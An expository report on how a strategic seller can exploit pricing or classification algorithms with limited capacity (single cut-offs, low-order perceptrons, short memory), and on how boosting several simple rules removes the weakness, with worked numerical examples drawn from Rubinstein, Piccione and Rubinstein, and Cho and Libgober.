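# Can a strategic opponent exploit a learning algorithm because its capacity is limited, and does that make the algorithm boundedly rational?

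## The learner, the counterpart and the standard of comparison

Game theory studies decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others do. Learning theory studies how well an algorithm can predict new cases from old ones. The two subjects meet when a learning algorithm acts for someone in a market, because the people it trades with may produce its data and may prefer some data to others. *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (Rubinstein, 1991) describes an early version of the problem, without a learning algorithm, in which a seller profits from buyers' limited ability to take in prices. Later work puts an algorithm in the buyer's place and asks whether its limits can be exploited in the same way, and whether it is boundedly rational. Bounded rationality is decision making under limits on information, memory or computation. Economists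 contrast it with the choices of an ideal player who has none of those limits.

Suppose a buyer delegates purchasing to such an algorithm. Each day a seller with zero costs names a price for one lot of some good. The lot is worth 10 to the buyer on good days and 4 on poor days, which are equally likely, and the buyer finds out which kind of day it was only after deciding. The algorithm fits a buying rule to a record of past prices and what each lot proved to be worth. The seller knows each morning what kind of day it is, knows how the algorithm works, and sets the price accordingly. *Machine Learning for Strategic Inference* (Cho and Libgober, 2021) analyses a general form of this situation, which also covers insurance contracts and job applicants who choose how much education to get. The learner is the player whose actions an algorithm sets. The counterpart is the strategic player whose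 choices generate the learner's data, though papers on the subject usually write "seller", "sender" or "optimizer".

### What the learner can fit

A classifier is a rule that maps each observation to an action. The buyer's classifier maps each price to "buy" or "reject". The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that the learner can fit to data, and the designer must choose it before seeing the data. Much of the literature focuses on one small class, the single-threshold classifiers, which take one action on one side of a cut-off and a different action on the other, such as "buy at 7 or below, reject above 7". Fitting means searching the class for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data.

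The class of rules is restricted because an algorithm that could search through every possible rule might choose one that simply memorises its data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an example of a memorising rule that fits its sample perfectly but gets half of all new cases wrong. For the buyer, such a rule would give the right answer at every price on the record and reject every other price, so it would be useless even one cent away from a familiar price. This is called overfitting, because the rule has fitted the accidents of the sample.

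No learning algorithm avoids this problem entirely. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning algorithm, and any sample smaller than half the number of possible cases, there is a distribution on which a perfect rule exists but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of new cases wrong. The learner can reduce this risk by using prior knowledge to rule out some classifiers in advance. Roth (2024), in *Learning Algorithms From Game Theory II*, explains informally that fitting old cases accurately with simple rules is enough to predict well on new cases from the same distribution. Cho and Libgober note another reason to limit the class of rules, which is that finding the best rule in a very large class may take too long to be practical. However, the best rule in a small class may still be a bad one. A larger class lowers that error but raises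 the risk of overfitting.

Learning theorists mostly measure the capacity of a class of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class "shatters" a set of prices if, for every way of labelling each price "buy" or "reject", it contains a rule that gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The number of rules in a class is a poor measure of its capacity, because there are infinitely many cut-offs on a line and yet a cut-off is easy to learn.

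If the only available rules have the form "buy below the cut-off", the VC dimension is 1. The class shatters a single price of 5, because a cut-off at 6 gives "buy" and a cut-off at 4 gives "reject". It does not shatter the two prices 5 and 8, because no cut-off gives "reject at 5, buy at 8". If the learner may also use rules of the form "buy above the cut-off", the VC dimension rises to 2. The simplest patterns that the rules still cannot produce involve three prices, such as "buy at 3, reject at 6, buy at 9". Each further cut-off that a rule may use adds one to the VC dimension.

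A class with a finite VC dimension comes with the guarantee that learning theorists call PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Let *D* be the distribution that cases come from, let *L_D(h)* be the share of new cases that a rule *h* gets wrong, and choose a margin ε and a risk of failure δ. If the learner sees enough cases, each an independent draw from *D*, and picks the rule *h* in its class *H* with the fewest mistakes on them, then with probability at least 1 − δ

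$$L_D(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L_D(h') + \varepsilon.$$

The number of cases needed is of the order of (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε², where *d* is the VC dimension, so halving the margin ε takes about four times the data. Far fewer cases are needed when some rule in the class is perfect. For example, with cut-offs in one direction, 74 cases give an error rate of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. These numbers hold for every *D*, even if the learner knows nothing about it. But *D* must stay the same while the learner gathers its sample, and future cases must also come from *D*.

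### When someone chooses the data

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain the guarantee with a shopper who learns to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. In their example, no one but the shopper has a stake in the rule, whereas here the seller has one too and partly chooses the distribution *D*.

In the mildest case, which Cho and Libgober model, a seller commits once to a random pricing policy, with one price lottery for good days and another for poor days, and never changes it. Prices and outcomes are then independent draws from one distribution, so the PAC guarantee still holds, and in time the learner comes close to the best rule in its class. But the seller can worsen the other term of the inequality by choosing a *D* for which even the best rule in the class is poor, for example by arranging prices so that the right pattern is buy, reject, buy. Statisticians speak of misspecification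 when the truth lies outside the set of models they are fitting. This is ordinarily bad luck, but here, as Cho and Libgober point out, the counterpart causes it. In their terms, the seller can exploit a learner that is "constrained rational", meaning that it ends up doing about as well as the rules open to it allow, but not "fully rational", meaning that it does about as well as any rule could.

The learner can also be the seller. *Adversarial learning for revenue-maximizing auctions* (2019) studies auctions in which the seller estimates bidders' valuations from past bids and then sets the terms of sale. Each bidder can choose a bidding strategy with those future terms in mind, and so shape the distribution that the seller's algorithm takes as input.

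A seller who adapts every round does more damage to the guarantee, because today's price now depends on what the learner has already seen. Suppose an algorithm buys at any price where past lots have, on average, been worth what they cost. For a hundred days the seller charges 9 on good days and 4 on poor ones. Fifty of those days are good, which leaves the algorithm with a surplus of 50 at a price of 9. The seller then charges 9 every day. The average lot is worth 7, so the buyer loses 2 a day, and the losses take about twenty-five days to use up the surplus. The PAC guarantee does not apply to those twenty-five days, because the sample came from one distribution and the new cases from another. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes the difference as the addition of a state. Each action by the counterpart changes the learner's accumulated experience,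 which changes its later replies, and a profitable plan may lead the learner through states that no fixed policy would produce. A patient buyer may also exploit a learning seller by turning down good offers to bring down future prices, and *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) reports a negative result, the "No Learning Theorem", that rests on this behaviour.

Finally, the counterpart may be the person the algorithm classifies. A loan applicant who knows that a lender's algorithm favours people with many phone contacts can add contacts without becoming more likely to repay. The applicant changes the features of the case, and a feature that used to predict repayment stops doing so. In the pricing example, the committed seller moves before the learner has fitted a rule, whereas the applicant moves once the rule is in place. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate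 Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) models people's incentives to alter their behaviour and uses the model to build decision rules that stay stable even when everyone can read them. The paper tests the method in a large field experiment in Kenya.

### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

The seller profits from the buyer's limits only if it earns more than it would from a buyer without limits. Making this comparison requires a few definitions.

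Commitment means that the counterpart fixes a policy in advance and cannot depart from it, even on a day when departing would pay. Rubinstein points out that the temptation is real: once buyers have settled on their purchasing rules, the seller may do better by dropping the policy that those rules answer. A buyer who knows the policy can treat the price as evidence. Suppose that the seller charges 6 on every good day and on half of the poor days, and 3 on the other poor days. When the buyer sees a price of 6, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a good day as

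$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac23,$$

so the lot is worth 8 on average. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given the policy, and at a price of 6 it is to buy. The rational reply is the complete plan of such actions, one for each price. A learner does not know the policy and has to work the rational reply out from its record, in which a third of the lots priced at 6 turned out to be worth only 4. Looking at single cases would mislead it. It needs the average at each price.

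The Stackelberg value, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a leader and a follower, is the most that the counterpart can earn by committing to a policy against a player who replies rationally. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) writes it as

$$\mathsf{Val}(G) = \max_{\alpha} \max_{\beta \in \mathsf{BR}(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, \beta),$$

where α is the counterpart's policy, BR(α) is the set of best responses to it, and *u_O* is the counterpart's payoff. In the example the value is 7. A flat price of 7 tells the buyer nothing about the day, the average lot is worth exactly 7, and the buyer is willing to buy. No policy can do better, because a rational buyer never buys at an expected loss, and so the seller cannot take in more than the lots are worth.

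At a price of exactly 7, the buyer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The second maximum in the formula breaks such ties in the counterpart's favour, a convention that *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls optimistic tie-breaking. A real algorithm might well reject a price of 7, but that hardly matters here because the counterpart could charge 6.99 and earn almost as much.

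In repeated play, the counterpart doesn't have to announce a policy, because if it follows the same one every round, a competent learner will in effect discover it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, make this precise for learners whose long-run average payoff falls at most a vanishing amount below that of the best single fixed action in hindsight. Against any such learner, the counterpart can secure an average payoff as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value. The counterpart can therefore get roughly this value without manipulating the learner, which makes it a sensible benchmark for manipulation. They also show that in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this value is the most the counterpart can average against these learners in the long run. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) calls an algorithm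 non-manipulable if no adaptive counterpart can beat the benchmark in the long run. It adjusts the benchmark for counterparts with a budget, who may gain just by spending more in some rounds than in others.

A learner can be fooled without being exploited. The seller in the earlier example built up the algorithm's confidence for a hundred days and then overcharged for twenty-five. Revenue was 50 × 9 + 50 × 4 = 650 over the first period and 25 × 9 = 225 over the second, for a total of 875 in 125 days, or 7 a day. The seller could have earned the same from a flat price of 7, with much less effort.

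### Three questions inside "exploitable"

People who call a learner exploitable may mean that the counterpart earns more than the Stackelberg value, that the learner does worse than a less limited learner would in its place, or that it does worse than it would if everyone were rational. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

Exploitation, limited capacity and bounded rationality sometimes go together. Take a buyer whose hypothesis class contains a single rule, "buy at 9 or below", and so has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible. The seller charges 9 every day and earns 9 instead of 7, while the buyer loses 2 a day. A less limited buyer would learn to refuse, and a rational buyer facing a rational seller would break even.

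If the one rule is instead "buy at 3 or below", capacity is still zero, but the best the seller can do is charge 3, and the buyer gains 4 a day. The answer to all three questions is no. Cho and Libgober prove that a designer can commit to a single-threshold classifier that holds the counterpart to any price at which it would still rather sell than not, provided the counterpart's gain from a sale does not depend on the state and is weakly concave in the price. They also prove that, under other conditions, a learner that always fits the best single-threshold classifier lets the counterpart come arbitrarily close to its own ideal outcome, even where a rational player would have prevented it.

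The comparison with a less limited learner depends on whether the counterpart can react. If the seller's price stays at 3, a buyer with a richer class also buys and also gains 4. If the seller can respond to the richer buyer, the price rises to about 7 and the gain disappears. More generally, extra capacity can hurt the learner only slightly when the counterpart's policy is fixed and data is plentiful, but it can eliminate the learner's whole gain when the counterpart responds to it.

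The counterpart can gain without the learner losing. In Rubinstein's model, the seller's extra profit comes from additional sales to the more capable buyers, and the limited buyers do about as well as they would if all buyers were rational. This report therefore uses "exploitation" to mean only that the counterpart earns more than the Stackelberg value. Showing that the learner also loses requires separate evidence.

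## The case that a limited classifier can be exploited

The basic argument that simple decision rules can be exploited comes from a pricing model that Rubinstein circulated as a working paper in 1991 and published in a journal in 1993. The buyers know the seller's policy, and each picks the best buying rule it can use. A good learner with plenty of data would end up with the same rule, so the model separates the effect of limited capacity from errors caused by too little data.

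### A market with a trap in it

This example illustrates Rubinstein's argument with numbers in place of his symbols. A hundred buyers each want one unit of a good. The market is in a high or low state with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. A unit is worth 20 to every buyer in the high state and 10 in the low state. Production costs nothing in the low state. In the high state, the first 50 units cost 12 each and every further unit costs 30, perhaps because the seller could have sold those units in another market. The seller commits in advance to a lottery over prices for each state and must serve everyone who accepts the price drawn.

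In the high state, the seller wants some customers but not too many. If 50 buyers paid 20 each, it would make a profit of 50 × 8 = 400. If all 100 paid 20 each, revenue would be 2,000 and costs would be 600 + 1,500 = 2,100, a loss of 100.

Suppose first that all the buyers are rational. They see the same price and know the same policy, so they reach the same conclusion, and either all of them accept or none do. Take any price that they accept, and let *q* be the probability of the high state given that price. They will pay no more than the unit is worth on average, so the seller's expected profit at that price is at most

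$$100\,[\,20q + 10(1-q)\,] - 2100q = 1000(1-q) - 100q .$$

This is never more than 1000(1 − *q*). Averaged over all the prices in the policy, the seller earns at most 1,000 times the probability of the low state, which is 500. The seller can get as close to 500 as it likes by charging a price such as 9.99 in the low state and a prohibitive price, such as 25, in the high state. This is wasteful, because nobody buys in the high state even though the first 50 units would cost 12 and be worth 20.

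Rubinstein assumes that a buyer accepts only if it expects a strictly positive surplus. If indifferent buyers instead did whatever suited the seller, the seller could charge exactly 10 and 20, have exactly 50 buyers accept in the high state, and earn 700. No seller could count on indifferent buyers doing this, so 500 is the sensible figure to use as the Stackelberg value.

Now suppose 60 of the buyers can place only one cut-off on the price line, so their rules are single-threshold classifiers, and the other 40 can place two. The seller announces that it will charge 19.9 in the high state. In the low state, it will charge 9.8 with probability 0.95 and 15 with probability 0.05.

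The price of 15 comes up only in the low state, so a buyer who pays it loses 5. The buyer gains 0.2 at a price of 9.8 and 0.1 at 19.9. The ideal rule is therefore to buy at 9.8, reject at 15 and buy at 19.9, which takes two cut-offs.

| Rule | Expected surplus | Cut-offs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy only at 9.8 | ½ × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095 | one |
| Buy only at 19.9 | ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 | one |
| Buy at every price | 0.095 + 0.05 − ½ × 0.05 × 5 = 0.02 | none |
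| Buy at 9.8 and 19.9, reject 15 | 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145 | two |

Never buying yields zero, and the remaining one-cut rules, which accept 15 along with just one of the other prices, lose money. So the 60 one-cut buyers buy only at 9.8, and in the high state only the 40 two-cut buyers accept. That is a number the seller can serve at the low cost. Its expected profit is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.95 \times 100 \times 9.8) + \tfrac12\,(40 \times 7.9) = 465.5 + 158 = 623.5 .$$

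The trap works if the seller charges 15 on between 2 and 50 per cent of low-state days. Below that range, the one-cut buyers would do better to buy at every price, and above it their best rule would be to buy only at 19.9. With smaller discounts, the seller can set the trap less often. At prices of 9.98 and 19.99, with a trap on 0.5 per cent of low-state days, profit rises to about 656. The ceiling is 660, the profit if everyone paid 10 in the low state and only the two-cut buyers paid 20 in the high state.

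Rubinstein describes the mechanism in terms of attention. The one-cut buyer uses its only cut-off to escape the trap, so it cannot also recognise a high price worth paying.

### Who gains, who loses, and why the buyers must differ

The seller earns 123.5 more than the Stackelberg value, so this is exploitation in the sense defined earlier. The one-cut buyer earns only 0.05 less than a two-cut buyer facing the same prices, and the gap falls to 0.005 under the policy that earns the seller 656. The limited buyer loses less from its limit as the seller gets closer to its ceiling. The limited buyer is also no worse off than it would be if everyone were rational, because the seller would then charge just under 10 in the low state and leave every buyer with almost nothing.

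The forty extra sales in the high state add 158 to expected profit, while the discount and the lost sales on trap days reduce it by 34.5. The seller uses the 60 one-cut buyers, since it profits when they stay away. But it takes almost nothing from them, so "exploited" is a harsh word for their treatment.

The seller's extra profit also depends on the other 40 buyers. If all 100 buyers have one cut-off and use the same rule, then all of them accept a price or none do, just as when all were rational. Each can still choose never to buy, so the seller cannot make them lose on average, and its profit cannot exceed the total gains from trade. Those gains are at most 1,000 in the low state and, because either all buyers trade or none do, at most zero in the high state, so the limit is again 500. The extra profit comes from the difference between the two groups, and a market of only limited buyers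 is no more profitable than a market of only rational ones.

The seller's ceiling depends on the mix of one-cut and two-cut buyers. Each two-cut buyer up to the fiftieth raises the ceiling by 4, because it adds a high-state sale with a profit of 8 half the time. Each one after that lowers the ceiling by 5, because serving it costs 30. By the ninetieth, the whole advantage is gone. A one-cut buyer would gain only 0.05 a day from a better algorithm, and the first ten buyers to upgrade would make the seller better off.

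Two assumptions narrow the model's reach. The first is that the seller may not turn customers away. If it could stop selling after 50 units, it would charge 19.9 in the high state and would not need the trap. Rubinstein accepts that the model's economic relevance depends on some institutional reason why the seller must serve local buyers at the local price. The second assumption is the rising cost. His later textbook chapter, *Choosing What to Know*, replaces it with a cost that depends on who is buying, which he thinks suits services such as education and consulting, where a less able client takes more work. Suppose there are two buyers, with the values unchanged, and in the high state the less able one costs 30 to serve and the more able one costs 12. The seller can then earn at most 10 from rational buyers, but close to 14 with the trap. In this version the seller wants to keep out the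 less able buyer, and can do so because of that buyer's limitation.

The other assumption is that the seller can commit to the lottery. Whenever the lottery produces a price of 15, nobody buys, and the seller gives up the 980 it could have earned by charging 9.8. But if it never charged 15, the limited buyers would have no reason to avoid high prices, and all 100 of them would buy in the high state.

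### A price in two parts

Rubinstein argues that a buyer can have trouble recognising a price because real offers are seldom single numbers. A shopper buying a stereo gets a list of component prices, taxes and service fees, and how the total divides among them may carry information. The second version of the model therefore splits the price into parts and limits the calculations a buyer can do with them.

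The buyer uses a perceptron, an idea from the early study of parallel computation. The perceptron applies a set of functions to the parts of the price and adds up the results, and the buyer buys if the sum is below a threshold α. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of parts that a single function may take as input. An order-1 perceptron can process each part in any way, but only separately. An order-2 perceptron can also compare two parts.

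The earlier example also works with the price split into two parts. In the high state the seller asks for 9.95 + 9.95. In the low state it asks for 4.9 + 4.9 with probability 0.95, and for 9.95 + 4.9 and 4.9 + 9.95 with probability 0.025 each. The mixed offers total 14.85 for something worth 10, so a buyer who accepts one overpays. The ideal rule is to buy only when the two parts are equal. An order-2 buyer can follow this rule by computing the squared difference between the parts, which is zero for the two good offers and about 25 for the two bad ones.

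An order-1 buyer cannot. Write *a* for 9.95 and *b* for 4.9, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the functions that it applies to the first and second parts. (More functions would not help, since all those that act on the same part add up to a single function.) To buy at both equal offers and reject both mixed ones, it would need

$$\varphi_1(a)+\varphi_2(a) < \alpha, \qquad \varphi_1(b)+\varphi_2(b) < \alpha,$$

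$$\varphi_1(a)+\varphi_2(b) \ge \alpha, \qquad \varphi_1(b)+\varphi_2(a) \ge \alpha .$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives φ₁(*a*) + φ₂(*a*) + φ₁(*b*) + φ₂(*b*) < 2α. Adding the other two shows that the same sum is at least 2α, so no choice of functions can satisfy all four inequalities.

The order-1 buyer can do slightly better than this suggests by rejecting one of the mixed offers and buying at the other three, which yields about 0.084. Buying only at 4.9 + 4.9 yields more, 0.095, so the buyer still doesn't buy in the high state. If 60 buyers are of order 1 and 40 of order 2, the seller again earns 623.5. The trap works because the buyer loses more by accepting even one mixed offer than it gains by buying in the high state.

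This version differs in substance, because the order-1 buyer is not limited by VC dimension, the measure learning theorists usually use. Its functions can have any shape, so it can label any list of offers correctly as long as no two of them have the same first part, and its VC dimension is therefore infinite. A buyer with one cut-off has a VC dimension of 2, yet the seller gets exactly as much out of either buyer. Exploitation depends on whether there is a profitable pattern that the buyer's rules cannot match, and a very rich class of rules can still lack the one pattern the seller needs. Rubinstein uses the perceptron because its limits can be proved, and does not claim that people process prices like perceptrons.

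### From one market to other games

Cho and Libgober extend the argument to other games with two states, and to a learner that has to fit its rule to a record of past offers. They show that a learner using the best single-threshold classifier lets the counterpart approach its ideal outcome if several conditions hold. The counterpart's favourite outcome must be an offer that the learner accepts in the low state, and a larger offer that the learner refuses in the high state. The learner must be exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing the high-state offer, and at least willing to accept the low-state one. Finally, the learner's gain from accepting must change in only one direction as the offer increases. (In the paper, the gain rises with the offer. This looks like a slip, since the proof needs an offer in between that the learner would lose by accepting in the low state, and in the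 pricing example the gain falls as the price rises.) The proof uses the same trap, in which the counterpart improves both offers slightly and occasionally makes the in-between offer in the low state.

The general result requires that the counterpart want the learner to refuse, but a seller facing a single buyer can always get a refusal by charging 25. The result therefore matters only where the counterpart cares which offer it makes even when the learner refuses. In Rubinstein's market, the seller cares because other buyers accept the same offer. The pricing example thus still needs a mixed population, though the general result also covers other cases in which a refused offer benefits the counterpart.

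Cho and Libgober also make a perhaps more important point about the design of algorithms. A designer choosing a hypothesis class for the buyers' algorithm might begin by working out what would happen if everyone were rational. The seller would charge about 10 in the low state and 20 or more in the high state, and a rational buyer would buy at 10 or below, which is a single-threshold classifier. The designer might conclude that single thresholds are enough, since the class contains the rule a rational buyer would use.

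The conclusion is wrong because the seller's choice of that policy depended on how rational buyers would have responded to the alternatives. A rational buyer would also have responded correctly to a price of 15. Once the seller knows that some buyers can't, it earns more from the policy with the trap, and the rational response to that policy is outside the class. The seller will keep the original policy only if the learner can also respond rationally to policies that the seller would then never use.

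Adding a second cut-off defeats this trap, but the seller can add another. Suppose the 60 limited buyers now have two cut-offs and the 40 abler ones have three. The seller still charges 19.9 in the high state. In the low state it charges 9.8 with probability 0.9, and 15 and 20 with probability 0.05 each. The ideal rule is now to buy at 9.8, reject at 15, buy at 19.9 and reject at 20, which takes three cut-offs and yields a surplus of 0.14. A two-cut buyer who wants both good prices has to accept one of the bad ones, which reduces its surplus to 0.015 if it accepts 15 and to −0.11 if it accepts 20. It does best by buying only at 9.8, which yields 0.09. The seller earns 599, somewhat less than before but still well above 500.

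Cho and Libgober argue that the same kind of scheme works against any finite number of cut-offs, though they only sketch the argument. The scheme needs some adjustment as the number grows. A buyer with three cut-offs can isolate one good price in the middle of the range, so putting a trap on either side of a single high-state price no longer works. The seller can instead spread the high state over many prices and put a trap between each pair of neighbours. A buyer with a fixed number of cut-offs can then isolate only a few of the good prices and has to give up the rest.

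The seller has an advantage over the designer, because each cut-off the designer adds increases the amount of data the learner needs, while the seller only has to respond by adding a few prices to a list. Cho and Libgober propose combining simple rules by boosting instead of enlarging the class further.

### Patterns that only some buyers can follow

A seller can also exploit limited memory, even without a hidden state. Piccione and Rubinstein (2003), in *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities*, consider buyers who try to predict tomorrow's price from the last few prices. Their main tool is the de Bruijn sequence, a type of repeating sequence such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, repeated forever. Someone who remembers the last three terms of this example can predict the next one with certainty, but someone who remembers only two can do no better than guess at random,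 because every pair of terms is followed by 0 half of the time and by 1 the other half.

In their pricing model, a seller with no costs faces two buyers whose situation never changes. Each buyer must pay 3 to come to the market and must decide whether to come before seeing the day's price. One values the good at 4 and the other at 6, so the low-value buyer comes if it expects an average price of at most 1, and the high-value buyer comes if it expects an average price of at most 3. The best constant price is 3, which attracts only the high-value buyer and earns the seller 3 a day. A constant price of 1 would attract both buyers but earn only 2 a day.

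Suppose that the low-value buyer remembers three prices and the high-value buyer only two. The seller can now charge 1 and 5 in the sequence above. The high-value buyer cannot tell the cheap days from the expensive ones, so it buys every day, expecting to pay 3 on average. The low-value buyer knows which days are cheap and buys only then. The seller earns an average of 3 a day from the high-value buyer and another 1 every second day from the low-value buyer, or 3.5 a day in all. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the seller could earn 3.6 a day by charging 6 on 40 per cent of days and 1 on the rest, provided that the low-value buyer's memory is long enough to follow the more complicated pattern.

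As in the market with the trap, neither buyer is worse off than under the best constant price, which left both with a surplus of zero. But here the limited buyer does substantially worse than an abler one would. If the high-value buyer could follow the pattern of 1s and 5s, it would buy only when the price was 1, gaining 2 each time and averaging 1 a day. It would not keep that gain for long, because a seller who knew of its better memory would go back to a constant price of 3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a constant price is optimal whenever the two buyers have equally long memories, and their proof also covers the case in which the high-value buyer has the longer one. Exploitation therefore again requires a difference in ability, and the high-value buyer must have the shorter memory.

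The same paper gives a second example, in which no seller sets the price. Two producers must each decide whether to hire a worker before they know the price of their product. The price alternates between 1 above the wage and 2 below it, in a pattern that only the producer with the longer memory can predict. The other producer expects to lose 0.5 on average by hiring, so it does not hire. The producer with the longer memory hires only when the price is about to be high, and earns an average profit of 0.5. At a constant price, both would have earned nothing. The profit comes from the consumer, and the producer with the shorter memory is no worse off than at a constant price. The paper calls this a toy model and does not claim that real price fluctuations arise this way.

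These results depend on what a player remembers as well as on how much. A player who recalls only the last term of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 will guess the next one correctly half of the time. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that if this player instead remembers only its own last guess and always switches, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is right six times out of eight. They find this puzzling, since the player's guesses have no influence on the sequence. The result also depends on luck, because a player who starts with 1 is right only a quarter of the time. Still, a seller who wants to hide a pattern from a limited learner has to know which facts the learner uses, not just how many memory slots it has.

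### Are these buyers too good at optimising?

The buyers in these models can use only simple rules, but they choose among those rules without error. A one-cut buyer, for example, cannot sort prices into three groups, yet it always picks the best of the rules open to it. One objection is that a buyer capable of this could surely manage a second cut-off. Rubinstein raised this objection in 1991, and *Choosing What to Know* describes it as a tension in many models of bounded rationality. The chapter's defence is that people handle routine decisions by rule and only occasionally consider whether the rule is a good one. When they do, they can think carefully, and they take into account that the rule has to be simple enough to follow every day.

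The assumption is easier to accept for algorithms, because many of them are built to search a fixed class for the best rule. The search is trivial for single cut-offs, because with a thousand different prices on record, there are only 1,001 places to put the cut-off. Cho and Libgober state that a learner fitting its rule to data will settle on a cut-off between the low price and the trap, just as a buyer who knew the policy would, though they cover this step in only one sentence.

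The seller's profit does, however, depend on how the learner weighs its mistakes. Suppose that the one-cut learner minimises the number of mistakes on its record. Buying at every price is a mistake only when 15 comes up, which is on 2.5 per cent of days, while buying only at 9.8 misses a worthwhile purchase on every high-state day, so this learner will buy at every price. The seller then has to serve all 100 buyers at a loss in the high state, and the policy that should have earned 623.5 earns 433. The policy works only on a learner that weighs each mistake by what it costs. Cho and Libgober's framework allows for such weights, but an off-the-shelf classifier that counts errors would not behave as the seller needs.

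The learner also takes a long time to find the rule the seller wants it to find. A price of 15 comes up about once in 40 days, and until the learner has seen one, its record favours buying at all prices. Under the policy that earns 656, the wait is about 400 days, and it grows longer as the seller's profit approaches its ceiling. A less patient seller can make the rule easier to learn by charging 9 and 19.5, with a trap on 15 per cent of low-state days. The limited buyer's best rule then beats its second-best by 0.125 instead of 0.045, but the seller's profit falls to 532.5, not far above what it could earn from rational buyers.

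The objection has some force, but it doesn't show that the limited buyer is safe. The learner that counts mistakes spoils the seller's plan but ends up with a surplus of 0.02, when the best one-cut rule would have given it 0.095. Optimising badly over simple rules doesn't protect the buyer, although committing in advance to a well-chosen simple rule, and refusing to refit it to the seller's prices, can.

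## The case that combining simple rules removes the weakness

Cho and Libgober respond to the trap by letting the learner fit several simple rules and take a weighted vote among them. A buyer with one cut-off must either buy only at 9.8 or accept the bad price of 15. A buyer that takes a majority vote of three one-cut rules can make the right decision at every price. They prove that, under certain conditions, a seller facing such a learner does best in the long run with the policy it would use against rational buyers.

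### The algorithm game

The proof concerns a game between the seller and whoever designs the buyers' algorithm. Before play begins, market conditions are set at random, such as what the good may be worth and how likely each value is. The seller learns these conditions and commits to a pricing policy, with one price lottery for each state. The designer, who does not learn the conditions, commits to an algorithm at the same time. Play then continues without end. In each period a new state arises, the lottery for that state produces a price, and the algorithm fits a classifier to its record and applies it to that price. The price and the payoffs are then added to the record. Each side wants the highest average payoff over the whole game.

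Cho and Libgober have in mind something like a sales platform that uses one algorithm for many products. The problem is hard because the designer does not know the sellers' costs or aims, and the algorithm observes only the payoffs from the buyer's actions, not the state.

The designer wants an algorithm that eventually imitates the rational reply to any policy. Formally, for every policy and every ε > 0, there must be a period after which the algorithm's action differs from the rational reply with probability less than ε. Cho and Libgober call this PAC learnability, but it is stronger than the PAC guarantee described earlier, which only ensures a result close to the best rule in the learner's class.

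An algorithm with this property removes the seller's reason to set traps. Whatever policy the seller commits to, its average profit eventually equals what it would earn from rational buyers, because mistakes in the early periods do not affect an average over unlimited time. The seller's best policy is therefore the one that works best against rational buyers. The designer has no reason to change the algorithm, since no reply to a given policy beats the rational one. The two choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

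Suppose the 60 one-cut buyers in the market with the trap switch to such an algorithm. All 100 buyers now reject 15 and accept 19.9. In the high state the seller takes in 1,990 and pays costs of 2,100, so its expected profit falls from 623.5 to 465.5 − 55 = 410.5. It would earn more, just under 500, by going back to charging 9.99 in the low state and 25 in the high state.

The limited buyers do not benefit from the switch. Each one's expected surplus falls from 0.095 under the trap to 0.005.

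### What the simple rules must be able to do

The theorem needs an algorithm that turns simple rules into rational replies, and this is possible only if the simple rules are good enough to start with. The condition is weak learnability. Let *y(p)* be the right action at price *p*, and let *d* be any set of weights on the seller's prices that add up to one. A class of rules is weakly learnable if there is a fixed margin ρ > 0 such that, for every *d*, some rule *h* in the class satisfies

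$$\sum_p d(p)\,\mathbf{1}[h(p) \neq y(p)] \le \tfrac12 - \rho .$$

The left-hand side is the share of the weight on which the rule is wrong. A coin toss would be wrong on half the weight. The rule has to do only slightly better, but it must do so however the weight is spread.

At the three prices 9.8, 15 and 19.9, the right answers are buy, reject and buy. "Buy only at 9.8" is wrong only at 19.9, "buy only at 19.9" is wrong only at 9.8, and "buy at every price" is wrong only at 15. Under any weighting, at least one of the three prices carries no more than a third of the weight, and the rule that is wrong only at that price has a weighted error of at most 1/3, which gives a margin of 1/6.

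Roth uses game theory to explain why such a modest ability is enough. Imagine a zero-sum game in which one player picks a price, the learner picks a rule, and the learner wins if the rule is right at that price. Weak learnability means that if the learner knows how the other player randomises, it can win more than half of the time. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do equally well if it has to commit first to a mixture of rules. Some fixed mixture must therefore give more than half of its weight to correct rules at every price, so a vote with those weights is never wrong. In the example, the mixture gives each of the three rules a third of the weight, and two of the three are right at each price.

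Cho and Libgober prove that single-threshold classifiers are weakly learnable for any finite set of prices. The main step starts with every price except the lowest. Either "always buy" or "never buy" is right on at least half of the weight on those prices. A rule with its cut-off just above the lowest price can give the better of these two answers above the cut-off and the right answer at the lowest price, so it beats a coin toss if the lowest price carries any weight. If it carries none, the same argument applies to the next price up.

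The condition can fail, as it does for the two-part price from the previous section. The buyer there should accept 9.95 + 9.95 and 4.9 + 4.9 but reject both mixed offers. If each simple rule puts a cut-off on only one of the two parts, every rule is right on exactly two of the four offers, which is no better than chance when the offers have equal weights. Voting doesn't help, because a vote among such rules only adds a function of the first part to a function of the second, as the order-1 perceptron did. Cho and Libgober avoid the problem by allowing a cut-off on any weighted sum of the parts. With a cut-off on the total price, the four offers reduce to three totals, 9.8, 14.85 and 19.9, and boosting works again. The designer therefore has to either know something about which combinations of terms matter or allow cut-offs on all combinations.

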